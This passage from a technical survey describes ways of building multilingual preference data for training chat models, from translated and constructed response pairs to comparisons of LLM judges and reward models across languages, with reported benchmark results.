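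*Language Chain in Alignment* gives a direct measure of how translated pairs perform. In it, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) translated 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs into five languages with OpenAI's gpt-5-chat. They compared ordinary DPO on the English and translated pairs with their own method, Cross-lingual Ranking Preference Optimization (CRPO). CRPO puts all four responses in one ranking, from best to worst:

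1. the chosen response in the target language
2. the chosen response in English
3. the rejected response in the target language
4. the rejected response in English

Four ranked responses make six pairs. CRPO applies the DPO loss to each of them, always with the prompt in the target language:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i \text{ above } j} \Delta_{ij} \left[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_i) - g(y_j)\,]\big)\right]$$

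As before, $g$ is a response's gain in probability over the reference model. The weight $\Delta_{ij}$ is larger for pairs of responses whose assigned values differ more and, in the main experiments, for adjacent pairs in the policy's current ordering. The full loss also trains the policy to imitate the top response. The table shows the percentage of the time gpt-5-chat preferred each trained model to the same model with fine-tuning only, so 50 means no change.

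| Policy | Method | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | DPO | 58.5 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 38.1 | 35.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | CRPO | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.0 | 43.7 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 60.4 | 60.4 | 66.0 | 47.0 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | CRPO | 62.4 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 62.2 | 55.7 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 56.1 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 27.3 | 24.6 |
| Mistral 7B | CRPO | 63.1 | 68.2 | 63.7 | 52.0 | 48.6 |

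Training on translated pairs with ordinary DPO improved the models in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean. In Swahili and Bengali, it made every model worse than no preference training, although Llama 3's drop in Swahili is within sampling error. Lee, Kim and colleagues attribute this to the models' weak ability in those languages, which they say makes training unstable. Poor translations could also have made more of the labels wrong in these languages. Translation can't be the whole explanation, because CRPO did better with the same translations, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

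The same model translated the training data and judged the results, so it may favour answers that resemble its own translations. A separate reward model also ranked CRPO above DPO in most cases, including Swahili for all three policies.

CRPO ranks a good English answer above a poor Swahili one even when the prompt is in Swahili. This is debatable, since someone who reads no English would prefer the Swahili answer.

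### Pairs with a built-in label

Most chat models answer better in English than in other languages. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving*, turned that gap into labels. The policy answers the same prompt in English and in German, for example, and translates each answer into the other language. Two rules then supply the labels:

$$\text{German prompt: } y_{\text{en}\to\text{de}} \succ y_{\text{de}} \qquad\qquad \text{English prompt: } y_{\text{en}} \succ y_{\text{de}\to\text{en}}$$

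The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and an arrow marks a translation. Asked in German why the sky is blue, a model might answer "Weil sich das Meer im Himmel spiegelt" (because the sea is reflected in the sky). Its English answer, translated into German, might be "Weil die Luft blaues Licht stärker streut als rotes" (because air scatters blue light more than red). The rule marks the translated answer as preferred without anyone reading either one.

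GPT-4 agreed with these labels for 57 percent of pairs in Spanish and Italian, 60 percent in French, 70 percent in German, 74 percent in Russian and 79 percent in Japanese. Each figure comes from 100 pairs and has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 10 points, so the Spanish labels may be no better than chance. Training on the labels still raised Llama 3 8B's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 14.7 to 22.2 percent after two rounds with 1,000 prompts in each of five languages. Training the model to imitate the translated English answers, without rejected responses, brought the win rate to only 18.3 percent and made the model's English worse.

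The method weakens the signal it relies on, because as the quality gap between languages narrows, it becomes a less reliable guide to which answer is better. In Russian, the first-round model beat the original in 70.9 percent of comparisons and lost in 9.4 percent. The second-round model beat the first-round model in only 31.6 percent and lost in 25.8 percent.

The same team then tried a finer score, in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It starts from a model that has already had DPO training on English pairs. By the algebra behind DPO, the change in a response's probability during that training is itself a reward score. The team used this score to label responses in other languages:

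$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x_{\text{en}})}{q(y \mid x_{\text{en}})} - \alpha |y|$$

Here $p$ is the probability the English-trained model assigns to the response, and $q$ is the probability the model assigned before that training. The prompt $x_{\text{en}}$ is in English, with an added instruction to answer in the target language. The last term penalizes the response's length $|y|$. The policy generates ten responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form the pair.

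For example, two Spanish answers to a question about storing bread are scored with $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 0.001 per character. The first has 400 characters, and training raised its log probability by 12, so it scores 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. The second has 100 characters, and its log probability rose by 3, so it scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and becomes the rejected response. If the first answer had been 1,200 characters long with the same rise in log probability, it would have scored 0 and been rejected instead.

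The team checked four ways of scoring against GPT-4o's choices, again with 100 pairs per language:

| Scoring method | Average agreement over five languages |
|---|---|
| English prompt, response in its own language | 66% |
| Reward model trained on votes from the website Chatbot Arena | 63% |
| Prompt and response both in their own language | 59% |
| English prompt, response translated into English | 52% |

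Without English, the last method's agreement was between 46 and 48 percent, which is no better than chance. The policy did the translating itself, and a stronger translator might preserve the ranking better, but the result shows that responses may not keep their ranking when translated.

Two rounds of training raised the average win rate from 13.7 to 26.4 percent. The team's earlier method reached 17.0 percent from the same starting model. In separate runs on languages with less data, the win rate rose from 14.2 to 29.6 percent in Thai and from 4.4 to 14.1 percent in Bengali, but only from 3.4 to 6.3 percent in Swahili.

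Mathematics allows a different test, which is whether an answer agrees with the English one. She, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *MAPO*, had a model solve each problem in English and several times in another language. They then scored each foreign-language solution by the probability that the translation model NLLB would translate it into the English solution:

$$s(y) = P_{\text{NLLB}}(y_{\text{en}} \mid y)$$

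In one example, 182 students want mashed potatoes on the menu, and 166 more than that want bacon. The English solution adds the numbers and gets 348. The model's Chinese solution subtracts them and gets 16 before training, but adds them after training. The solution that adds is much closer to the English text, so it would be the chosen response in a preference pair.

Three rounds of DPO raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over ten languages from 41.2 to 57.4 percent on problems unlike its training data. On a second test, the average rose only from 39.5 to 41.6 percent, and English accuracy fell from 52.0 to 45.6 percent. The score does not depend on whether the English solution is right, so when it is wrong, a Chinese solution that repeats the error scores higher than a correct one.

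The last kind of pair is made by deliberately worsening a good response. Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, used Chinese answers written by people as the chosen responses. They made the rejected responses by having a model translate each answer into English and back. They discarded pairs whose wording overlapped too little, since the meaning might have changed, or too much, since there was then no difference in style to learn. They wanted to remove subtle errors. For example, before training, Llama 3.1 ended a Chinese essay about a ping-pong contest with "胜利者被宣布出来", a literal version of "the winner was announced". The sentence is grammatical, but Chinese writers seldom use the passive this way. After training, the model wrote that the fastest player had won.

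Guo and colleagues measured how far the sentence structures in a model's output differ from those in human writing. Training Llama 3.1 on its own spoiled answers reduced this divergence from 12.2 to 9.4 for question answering, but only from 12.63 to 12.59 for essays. The model's word choice did not improve in either task. The method also needs many answers by native writers. The team found too few even in French, so it tested only Chinese.

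In the same study, the team also asked people to rate the naturalness of individual texts, but the raters found this hard and the attempt failed. An odd passive looks acceptable once but becomes a fault when it keeps recurring. A labelling model that compares two answers at a time may miss the fault for the same reason, whereas a constructed pair doesn't depend on anyone noticing it.

Shmidman and colleagues constructed pairs to correct a narrower fault. Their model tended to continue in English after a long English search result, even when the user had written in Hebrew. The model could already answer in Hebrew when instructed to, so they added that instruction, collected the response, and deleted the instruction from the finished pair. The model thus learned to answer in Hebrew without the instruction.

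### What else the policy can learn

The DPO loss falls whenever the chosen response gains on the rejected one, whatever the reason. If most chosen responses come from one generator, and that generator usually opens with a compliment, the policy can reduce its loss by opening with compliments. The methods above leave different contrasts of this kind:

| Source of the pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response | Unintended contrast |
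|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Mostly Command R+, written directly | Mostly Command, translated | Generator, translation |
| Language imbalance, prompts outside English | Policy's English answer, translated | Policy's direct answer | Translation, often language |
| Implicit rewarding | Policy's answer | Policy's answer | Length |
| She and colleagues | Policy's answer | Policy's answer | Closeness to English wording |
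| Guo and colleagues | Written by a person | Rewritten by a model | Human or machine author |

The evidence is clearest for length. In the implicit rewarding experiments, the win rate rose by 12.7 points, but by only 6.0 after a correction for longer answers. Responses grew by a third on average. When the team left out the length penalty in the first round, responses grew by almost half. The uncorrected win rate was then higher than with the penalty (23.1 percent against 21.9), but the corrected rate was lower (14.3 against 16.5), so a developer who looked only at the uncorrected rate would have dropped the penalty.

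The language of the answers can dominate the labels in the same way. The language imbalance method's labels were most accurate in Japanese and Russian, where Llama 3 often answered in the wrong language. GPT-4 scored its direct answers 0.8 out of 10 in Japanese and 2.2 in Russian, against 9.6 in English. After one round of training, the accuracy of the Japanese labels dropped sharply, although the training data contained no Japanese. The policy had learned to answer in the language of the prompt, and the remaining differences between its answers were much harder to rank. A dataset can thoroughly train a model to answer in the right language, which is useful, and still contain little information about what makes a Japanese answer good.

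The methods also differ in whether they favor translationese. Outside English, the language imbalance rule always chooses the translated answer. Guo and colleagues always reject the text that has passed through English, and Dang and colleagues usually reject the translation. A developer who mixed these datasets would be training the model both toward and away from translationese.

Using the same generator for both responses, in the same language and without translation, removes most of these contrasts, though length still needs to be checked. With several generators, it helps if each one's responses are preferred in some comparisons and rejected in others.

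### Other companies' outputs and recent releases

Terms of use also restrict the choice of generator. Providers of closed models commonly forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs, and some open-weight licences also set conditions. Machine translations and machine-generated preference labels are model outputs too, so developers have to check the terms for the translator and the labelling model as well as the generator. Translating an existing dataset doesn't change where its responses came from, so the original generator's terms may still apply. Developers can largely avoid the problem by having the policy generate and score its own response pairs.

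*TOWER+* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) describes how the translation company Unbabel obtained responses to compare for a multilingual model family. For one set of prompts, the team collected responses from six open-weight models whose licences allow commercial use, including Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3. For prompts from UltraFeedback, it sampled responses from its own model. A reward model then picked the best and worst response to each prompt.

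Rei and colleagues first tried reward models built on Gemma 2 and found that these favoured answers from Gemma models, one of which was among the generators. They then switched to INF-ORM, a reward model built on Llama 3, which showed no such preference for Llama's answers.

For translation tasks, they added pairs from professional linguists, who had corrected the output of an earlier Tower model. The corrected version is the chosen response and the original is the rejected one. These pairs also have a built-in label, but a person made the improvement. DPO improved translation quality little or not at all over the fine-tuned model, so the team switched to a weighted variant of DPO.

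Dicta-LM 3.0 relied more on translation and on GPT-4o, a closed model. Its finished preference dataset has 260,000 examples, including some pairs constructed to teach the model to call itself Dicta-LM instead of ChatGPT.

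## Choosing the model that does the labelling

Once every prompt has its candidate responses, a labelling model decides which ones are better. Developers of multilingual datasets have four main options:

- a general LLM judge, such as GPT-4, which Devine used for Mitsu
- an LLM judge with further training on judgments in several languages, such as M-Prometheus or mR3
- a reward model that learned from English preferences but started from a multilingual language model
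- an English-language judge that reads machine translations of the responses, as in Okapi

### Accuracy in 23 languages

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-REWARDBENCH*, a test that later studies have used to compare labelling models across languages. They started with RewardBench, a set of 2,985 English prompts, each with two responses and a human-validated label marking the better one. They used Google Translate to translate the prompts and responses into 23 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. They then removed items that depend on English, such as a request for two words that rhyme with "moon", and programming tasks that translate badly. That left 2,869 items per language, about half of them reasoning problems and the rest chat and safety prompts. A labelling model gets an item right if it picks the response labelled better in English, so guessing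 scores 50 percent.

Native speakers checked samples of the data and at first agreed with the English labels on 84.1 percent of items in Hindi, 86.7 percent in Indonesian and 80.0 percent in Spanish. Most disagreements concerned safety prompts where an annotator had chosen a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. Agreement rose to between 94 and 98 percent after the team filtered the data and discussed these cases with the annotators, so the later figures are not an independent check.

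The table gives accuracy for two LLM judges and two reward models in some of the languages. Cohere trained the Aya Expanse model for multilingual use.

| Language | GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | Aya Expanse 32B (LLM judge) | URM Llama 3.1 8B (reward model) | Tülu 2.5 13B (reward model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 83.9 | 73.0 | 79.4 | 75.2 |
| Spanish | 84.7 | 72.7 | 79.8 | 74.8 |
| Chinese | 83.1 | 72.6 | 79.0 | 65.7 |
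| Indonesian | 83.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 66.8 |
| Arabic | 83.7 | 70.1 | 76.7 | 61.9 |
| Turkish | 82.9 | 70.4 | 75.5 | 61.6 |
| Persian | 81.9 | 68.1 | 74.2 | 57.7 |
| Hindi | 83.2 | 70.4 | 72.9 | 56.3 |
| Hebrew | 82.4 | 70.5 | 64.0 | 57.2 |
| Average, all languages | 83.5 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 66.9 |

GPT-4 Turbo is about equally accurate in every language. Tülu 2.5 is a usable judge in Portuguese but only slightly better than chance in Hindi. On average, the LLM judges tested scored 3 percent lower on the translations than on the English original, and the reward models more than 8 percent lower. The gap is widest in ordinary chat, which makes up much of a typical preference dataset. URM's score fell 20.8 points there and GPT-4 Turbo's fell 1.6.

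Some of the accuracy gap between English and other languages may come from translation errors rather than poorer judgement. When Gureja and colleagues repeated the test with texts from NLLB, a weaker translator, accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than with Google Translate. That difference is about as large as the average gap for LLM judges.

Labelling models have improved since 2024. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, and Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, report these averages on the same benchmark:

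| Labelling model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | General LLM judge | 90.8 |
| mR3 14B | LLM judge with multilingual training | 89.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General LLM judge | 89.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | General LLM judge | 88.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Reward model, English preferences | 88.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | General LLM judge | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o | General LLM judge | 81.1 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | LLM judge with multilingual training | 79.5 |
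| Magistral Small | General LLM judge | 78.9 |

Open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters now beat GPT-4 Turbo on this test, but differences of a few points between studies mean little. *M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports 80.8 percent for Qwen2.5 14B, for which Anugraha and colleagues got 77.2 percent. It also reports 85.8 percent for a version of GPT-4o released three months after the one in the table.

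### What a translated benchmark leaves out

M-RewardBench takes its labels from English. A model that applied English speakers' preferences perfectly in every language would get full marks, even on prompts where Indonesian speakers prefer the other response. Gureja and colleagues found some such reversals but did not build a test for them.

Translation also limits what the items can contain. Both responses went through the same translator, so the labelling model never has to choose between translated text and text that a model wrote directly in the language. The benchmark has no Korean answers with stray English words, and no Spanish rhymes replace the English ones that were removed. It also doesn't include any language with very little text available, such as Yoruba.

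Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Eval*, designed a benchmark around these gaps. Its main part has 4,981 items in 18 languages, including Swahili and Basque. It uses translation only for some of the material, and each subset has its own way of making one response better:

| Subset | Languages | Better response | Worse response | GPT-4 | Best of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11 | Model's solution with the right answer | Model's solution with a wrong answer | 83.5 | 83.5 |
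| Chat | 7 | Reply that OpenAssistant volunteers ranked higher | Reply they ranked lower | 72.4 | 74.8 |
| Linguistics | 6 | Right answer about rhymes, homophones or alphabetical order | Wrong answer | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Language mixing | 7 | Answer that a native speaker approved | The same answer with foreign words inserted | 82.6 | 97.6 |
| Safety | 10 | Refusal written in the language | Harmful answer, machine-translated | 42.6 | 81.7 |

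The subset scores show differences in ability that a single average would hide. GPT-4o, for example, scored 87.1 percent on linguistics but only 69.2 percent on language mixing, so it failed to prefer the answer that didn't mix languages about three times in ten. In a preference dataset, such errors would teach the policy that mixing languages is acceptable.

Only the chat subset tests agreement with people's preferences, and all twelve models scored between 63 and 75 percent on it. The best of them may be close to the ceiling, since InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another at about that rate. The subset has only 444 items in seven languages, which is too few to compare models within one language.

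A separate part of MM-Eval covers 122 languages with identical content. The better response is a reading-comprehension exercise that people have translated. The worse one combines a passage, question and answers from different exercises, so it makes no sense. Son and colleagues asked whether the scores separate the two equally well in every language. If $D_i$ is the average score of the good exercises minus that of the bad ones in language $i$, their index is

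$$\text{LCI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{D_i}{D_{\max}}$$

where $N$ is the number of languages and $D_{\max}$ is the largest gap in any of them. Suppose a judge gives good and bad exercises 4.8 and 1.2 in English, a gap of 3.6, and 3.9 and 2.1 in Basque, a gap of 1.8. The index for the two languages is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. A judge that treated all languages alike would score 1.

As in this example, Son and colleagues found that the models gave good responses lower scores and bad responses higher ones in languages with less data. The better response can still score higher than the worse one, so the preference labels may still be correct. But a developer who keeps only pairs with a score gap of at least 2 would keep the English pair and throw away the Basque one.

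Labelling models' rankings on MM-Eval also correlated significantly with how well they picked the best of several responses, whereas their rankings on English and machine-translated benchmarks did not.

### Same answer, different verdict

A judge can have a high average accuracy and still treat the same content differently across languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with five LLM judges and five datasets of parallel texts that together cover 25 languages. The tasks were reading comprehension, mathematics, translation, summarization and dialogue. The judges read one answer at a time and either marked it correct or incorrect, or graded it from 1 to 5. Every answer was the dataset's own reference answer, so the ideal verdict was always "correct" and the ideal grade always 5.

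Fu and Liu measured consistency with kappa, a number that corrects agreement for what chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of items on which two sets of verdicts agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree if they were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Suppose a judge reads the same 100 answers in English and in Thai, and rejects five in each language but only one in both. The verdicts agree on 92 answers. Unrelated verdicts that each accept 95 percent of answers would agree on 90.5 percent (0.95² + 0.05²). Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, despite the 92 percent agreement. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two raters, and Fu and Liu count each language as one rater.

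They put the average at about 0.3, but their published values average 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades. The agreement column is calculated from the other two using the formula above.

| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Agreement between two languages | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading comprehension | 97.7% | 96% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, reading comprehension | 92.0% | 91% | 0.37 |
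| Llama 3.3 70B, reading comprehension | 79.0% | 69% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 79% | 0.54 |

GPT-3.5 has a low kappa because it rejects few answers and rejects different ones in different languages, but its verdicts in any two languages agree 96 percent of the time. GPT-4o has the highest kappa in the table on summaries, yet its verdicts there conflict about one time in five. So most verdicts can stay the same across languages even when kappa is near 0.3. Llama 3.3 does worse by any measure, since its verdicts on the same answer differ in almost a third of comparisons.

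A developer needs a judge that is both consistent and accurate. A judge that marks the same wrong answer as correct in ten languages is consistent but inaccurate. Fu and Liu could not detect this fault because their data contained no wrong answers, so a judge that accepted everything would have had perfect accuracy. They also did not ask the judges to compare two responses, and a judge that is stricter in Telugu than in English might still rank two Telugu responses correctly.

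Within those limits, neither size nor multilingual training reliably helped. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 were not consistently better than smaller ones, and on translation the 14-billion-parameter version had a higher kappa than the 72-billion one. The multilingual model Aya Expanse was no more consistent than the best general models. Verdicts in European languages such as Spanish and German tended to agree more with those in English. On mathematics, Llama 3.3's verdicts in Telugu agreed with its English ones barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.002).

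Requiring GPT-4o to explain its grades raised kappa for reading comprehension from 0.25 to 0.32, but detailed rules for each grade lowered it. A majority vote of three open models usually beat the worst of the three, so voting protects a developer who doesn't know which model is worst. For correct-or-incorrect verdicts, the vote beat the best model on only two of the five tasks.

### Training a judge on multilingual judgments

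Pombal and colleagues trained their M-Prometheus judges on judgments that were themselves synthetic. They began with an existing English collection made with GPT-4. Then they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,000 scoring guides and asked it to write new material in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, because it wrote more fluently in those languages than the GPT-4 models did. The procedure was as follows:

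1. Claude writes five prompts for each scoring guide.
2. It writes five responses to each prompt, one deliberately at each quality level from 1 to 5, with an explanation of the score in English.
3. The team pairs the level-5 response with each of the other four, and the level-4 response with the level-2 one.
4. Claude explains in English why the higher-level response in each pair is better.

Nobody rated these responses after Claude wrote them, so each label records the quality Claude was asked for. If Claude was asked for a poor Greek answer but wrote a good one, the judge learned from a wrong label. The team also had Claude write 80,000 translations at five quality levels, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the combined data.

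To find out which additions to the English collection mattered, Pombal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter judges on that collection plus one addition at a time. The last column comes from a practical test in French, Chinese and Hindi. Each judge picked the best of 30 answers from a small model, and another LLM judge compared the picks with the small model's normal output. A score of 50 means no improvement.

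| Added to the English judgments | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | Win rate of picked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.6 | 78.2 | 61.4 |
| Translated judgments, 3 languages | 62.8 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Judgments written in 3 languages | 64.8 | 76.9 | 68.7 |
| Judgments written in 5 languages | 66.2 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| Judgments of translations | 67.5 | 78.0 | 59.7 |

Material written directly in each language did better than translated material on MM-Eval and in the practical test, but worse on M-RewardBench, which is itself translated. A developer who looked only at M-RewardBench would have chosen the translated data or added nothing. Most of these differences are small, and the choice of starting model mattered more. With the same English judgments, M-RewardBench accuracy ranged from 64.5 percent for a judge built on Mistral to 78.2 percent for one built on Qwen2.5. Judges built on Aya Expanse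 and EuroLLM, which have more multilingual training, scored in between.

The trained 14-billion-parameter judge scored 77.3 percent on MM-Eval, up from 68.2 percent for the model it started from, but it scored slightly lower than that model on M-RewardBench. Some of the MM-Eval gain may come from learning the task format, since Anugraha and colleagues got 78.0 percent from the same starting model using their own instructions and no further training.

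For mR3, Anugraha and colleagues collected over three million existing examples in 125 languages. Two of the six sources record people's preferences between responses, and the other four cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. GPT-4.1 wrote scoring guides where the sources had none. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, then judged each example three times: once with instructions and reasoning in English, once with instructions in the example's language and reasoning in English, and once with both in the example's language. The team kept an example only if all three verdicts matched the known answer, and dropped those that a smaller model judged correctly all five times. The team selected 100,000 examples in 72 languages from the remaining 441,199, favouring the hard ones, and fine-tuned Qwen3 models on them.

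Unlike M-Prometheus, mR3 learned from verdicts that could be checked against existing answers. But the filter removes examples that GPT-OSS-120B gets wrong in any of the three settings, and such examples are probably more common in low-resource languages.

Training raised the 14-billion-parameter model from 88.5 to 89.2 percent on M-RewardBench and from 84.3 to 86.1 percent on MM-Eval. The smaller versions gained more. English worked best for both instructions and reasoning, before and after training. Reasoning in the language of the responses improved the most, and after training it scored higher than the original model did when reasoning in English. That helps if speakers of the language will read the explanations. Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated mR3's explanations 2.78 out of 3 for factual correctness, against 2.06 for the original Qwen3 model's.

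A judge's higher benchmark score did not guarantee a better chat model. Anugraha and colleagues trained the same policy twice, once with labels from mR3 and once with labels from Nemotron-Multilingual, a 49-billion-parameter judge. mR3 scored almost ten points higher on MM-Eval. The policy trained on mR3's labels did better in knowledge and mathematics, but in open-ended chat it won 45.2 percent of comparisons with GPT-4.1 mini, while the other policy won 47.0 percent.

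### Reward models that learned from English

Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward model needs preferences in only one language if the language model it is built on is multilingual. DPO needs only the order of responses to the same prompt, in the same language. If two Danish responses score 1.1 and 0.4 while equally good English ones score 3.1 and 2.4, the Danish scores are too low, but the better Danish response still ranks first.

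Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model they used, was built on Qwen3 8B and trained only on English preferences. It scored 88.2 percent, far above the 66.9 percent of Tülu 2.5, which was built on Llama 2, an older and mainly English model. Policies trained on Skywork-Reward-V2's labels improved in most of the languages tested. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports similar transfer on an easier task, deciding whether an answer matches a reference. A small judge trained only in English was 96.5 percent accurate in German, and 97.5 percent accurate after some multilingual training.

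The 88.2 percent doesn't show whether Hindi speakers share those English preferences, though, because M-RewardBench takes its labels from English.

The practical advantage of a reward model is speed. For each language, Zhang and colleagues generated 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the reward model scored all 1.28 million responses. An LLM judge that compared every pair of responses would have needed 2,016 comparisons per prompt.

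### Translating before judging

The remaining option is to show the judge only English, which avoids its weakness in other languages. Okapi did this in 2023. According to Gureja and colleagues, the project translated English instructions into other languages, had a model respond, and translated the responses back into English for ChatGPT to rank. It then trained a reward model on the rankings.

The ranking can't reflect anything that translation removes. The two answers about the capital of Kenya, one in Swahili and one in English, both read "The capital of Kenya is Nairobi" after translation, so the judge has no reason to choose the Swahili one. Translation can also hide unnatural phrasing, the wrong level of politeness and stray foreign words, and it can add errors of its own. In Yang and colleagues' test of scoring methods, translating the responses into English first reduced agreement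 with GPT-4o to about chance.

Translation is safer when the judge only has to identify the position an answer takes. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models in eight languages about government actions that restrict people's rights. They translated the answers into English, and GPT-4.1 rated each on a five-point scale from strong rejection to strong endorsement. On a sample of 100 answers, two people gave the same rating 56 percent of the time and were within one point of each other 95 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 differed by two or more points from either person on only four answers. To check their translated scenarios, the researchers translated them back into English and found the meaning close to the original. They still advise extra caution with Zulu, and translation is least reliable in low-resource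 languages, where it would help a judge most.

### Judges in low-resource languages

Studies from 2026 find that LLM judges in these languages do well on some questions and badly on others. They do best when the categories are broad. *Synthetic Data Generation Pipeline for Low-Resource Swahili Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports strong agreement between LLM judges and people. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges decided whether a model had complied with or refused a request for misinformation, and they matched human annotators more than 85 percent of the time in most languages, but less often in Igbo.

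A judge can miss differences in meaning even when its agreement with a native speaker is high. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the judge compared the meaning of English and Swahili answers and agreed with a native speaker 95 percent of the time. But it treated "they're still learning" and "ni utoto tu" (it is just childishness) as similar, and the native speaker did not, because "utoto" is harsher.

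Fluency is harder to judge. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares LLM judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Their scores had a correlation of 0.46 for grammar and 0.33 for coherence, but only 0.16 for the quality of the Bashkir itself, which is not statistically significant. On quality, the judges ranked GPT-2, a small, old model, above a Yandex model with eight billion parameters, while native speakers ranked the Yandex model higher. Training a chat model on preferences labelled by those judges could make its Bashkir worse.

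Disagreement over scores matters less if the judge ranks responses in the right order. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with a human annotator on 1,238 responses and four criteria. On one criterion, the two gave the same score only 22 percent of the time because Gemini scored higher, yet their scores had a rank correlation of 0.88. Those scores would still produce mostly sound preference pairs. On two other criteria, the rank correlation was below 0.3, and rescaling the scores would not fix that. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers gave language lessons higher average scores than GPT-5.2 did across ten African languages, with larger gaps in Yoruba and Zulu. Averages don't show whether the speakers and the model would choose the same response.

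A judge that repeats its own judgments consistently may still be inaccurate. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge marked and classified passages in AI-generated stories. In Hausa, the passages it marked had an overlap score of 0.82 out of 1 between runs. Their overlap with the human annotations was 0.08 for exact matches and 0.20 when partial matches counted. The human annotators also agreed less with one another than the judge did with itself, so the task has no firm standard. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests a judge without annotators by damaging good responses and checking whether the judge detects the damage. For a small Qwen2.5 judge, accuracy alone understated the difference between languages. Swahili and Hindi were 23 points apart once the score included penalties for bias.

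Several of these judges are small or old, and newer ones may do better. But the results vary too much by language and criterion for a developer to infer a judge's accuracy in Igbo from its accuracy in Swahili. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi among the languages with very low agreement between judges and people. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends testing both the judge and its instructions in each language before use, and warns against treating poor results as a reason to leave out low-resource languages.

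## Ranking the responses and filtering by agreement

An LLM judge can score each response separately, compare two at a time or rank the whole list at once. It may also give a different answer when given the same responses again. So the developer has to decide how to prompt the judge, how many times to do so, and how to handle conflicting answers.

### Scoring, comparing and ranking

The three formats differ most in cost. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) counts $n$ judgments to score $n$ responses and $n(n-1)$ to compare every pair in both orders. Mitsu has seven responses per prompt, which gives these totals:

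| Method | Calls to the judge | Responses the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Score each response | 7 | 7 |
| Compare every pair once | 21 | 42 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | 42 | 84 |
| Rank the list once | 1 | 7 |
| Rank the list five times | 5 | 35 |

Providers charge by the length of the text, so one call that ranks the full list costs more than one that compares two responses. Even so, ranking the full list five times uses less input text than one round of pairwise comparisons.

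Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether the cheaper formats are less accurate. One test used pairs of answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part chat questions. They counted how often GPT-4o agreed with the human judges, using only pairs on which those judges were unanimous. The table shows the results for the best variant of each format.

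| What GPT-4o did | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Scored each answer separately | 83.6% |
| Compared two answers, in both orders | 87.3% |
| Compared every pair within one call, then wrote the ranking | 83.7% |
| Wrote the ranking directly | 86.8% |

Direct ranking was about as accurate as pairwise comparison. Smaller judge models were often more accurate when they scored responses than when they chose between two. On RewardBench, for example, Llama 3.1 8B reached 79.3 percent accuracy by scoring and 74.2 percent by choosing.

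Scores can produce ties. On a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o gave both responses the same score in 17 percent of RewardBench pairs. Wang and colleagues broke these ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If a judge puts 60 percent on a 7 and 40 percent on an 8, for example, the response gets 7.4. On the tied pairs, this picked the better response 72 percent of the time. The method needs no extra calls, but the provider has to reveal the probabilities.

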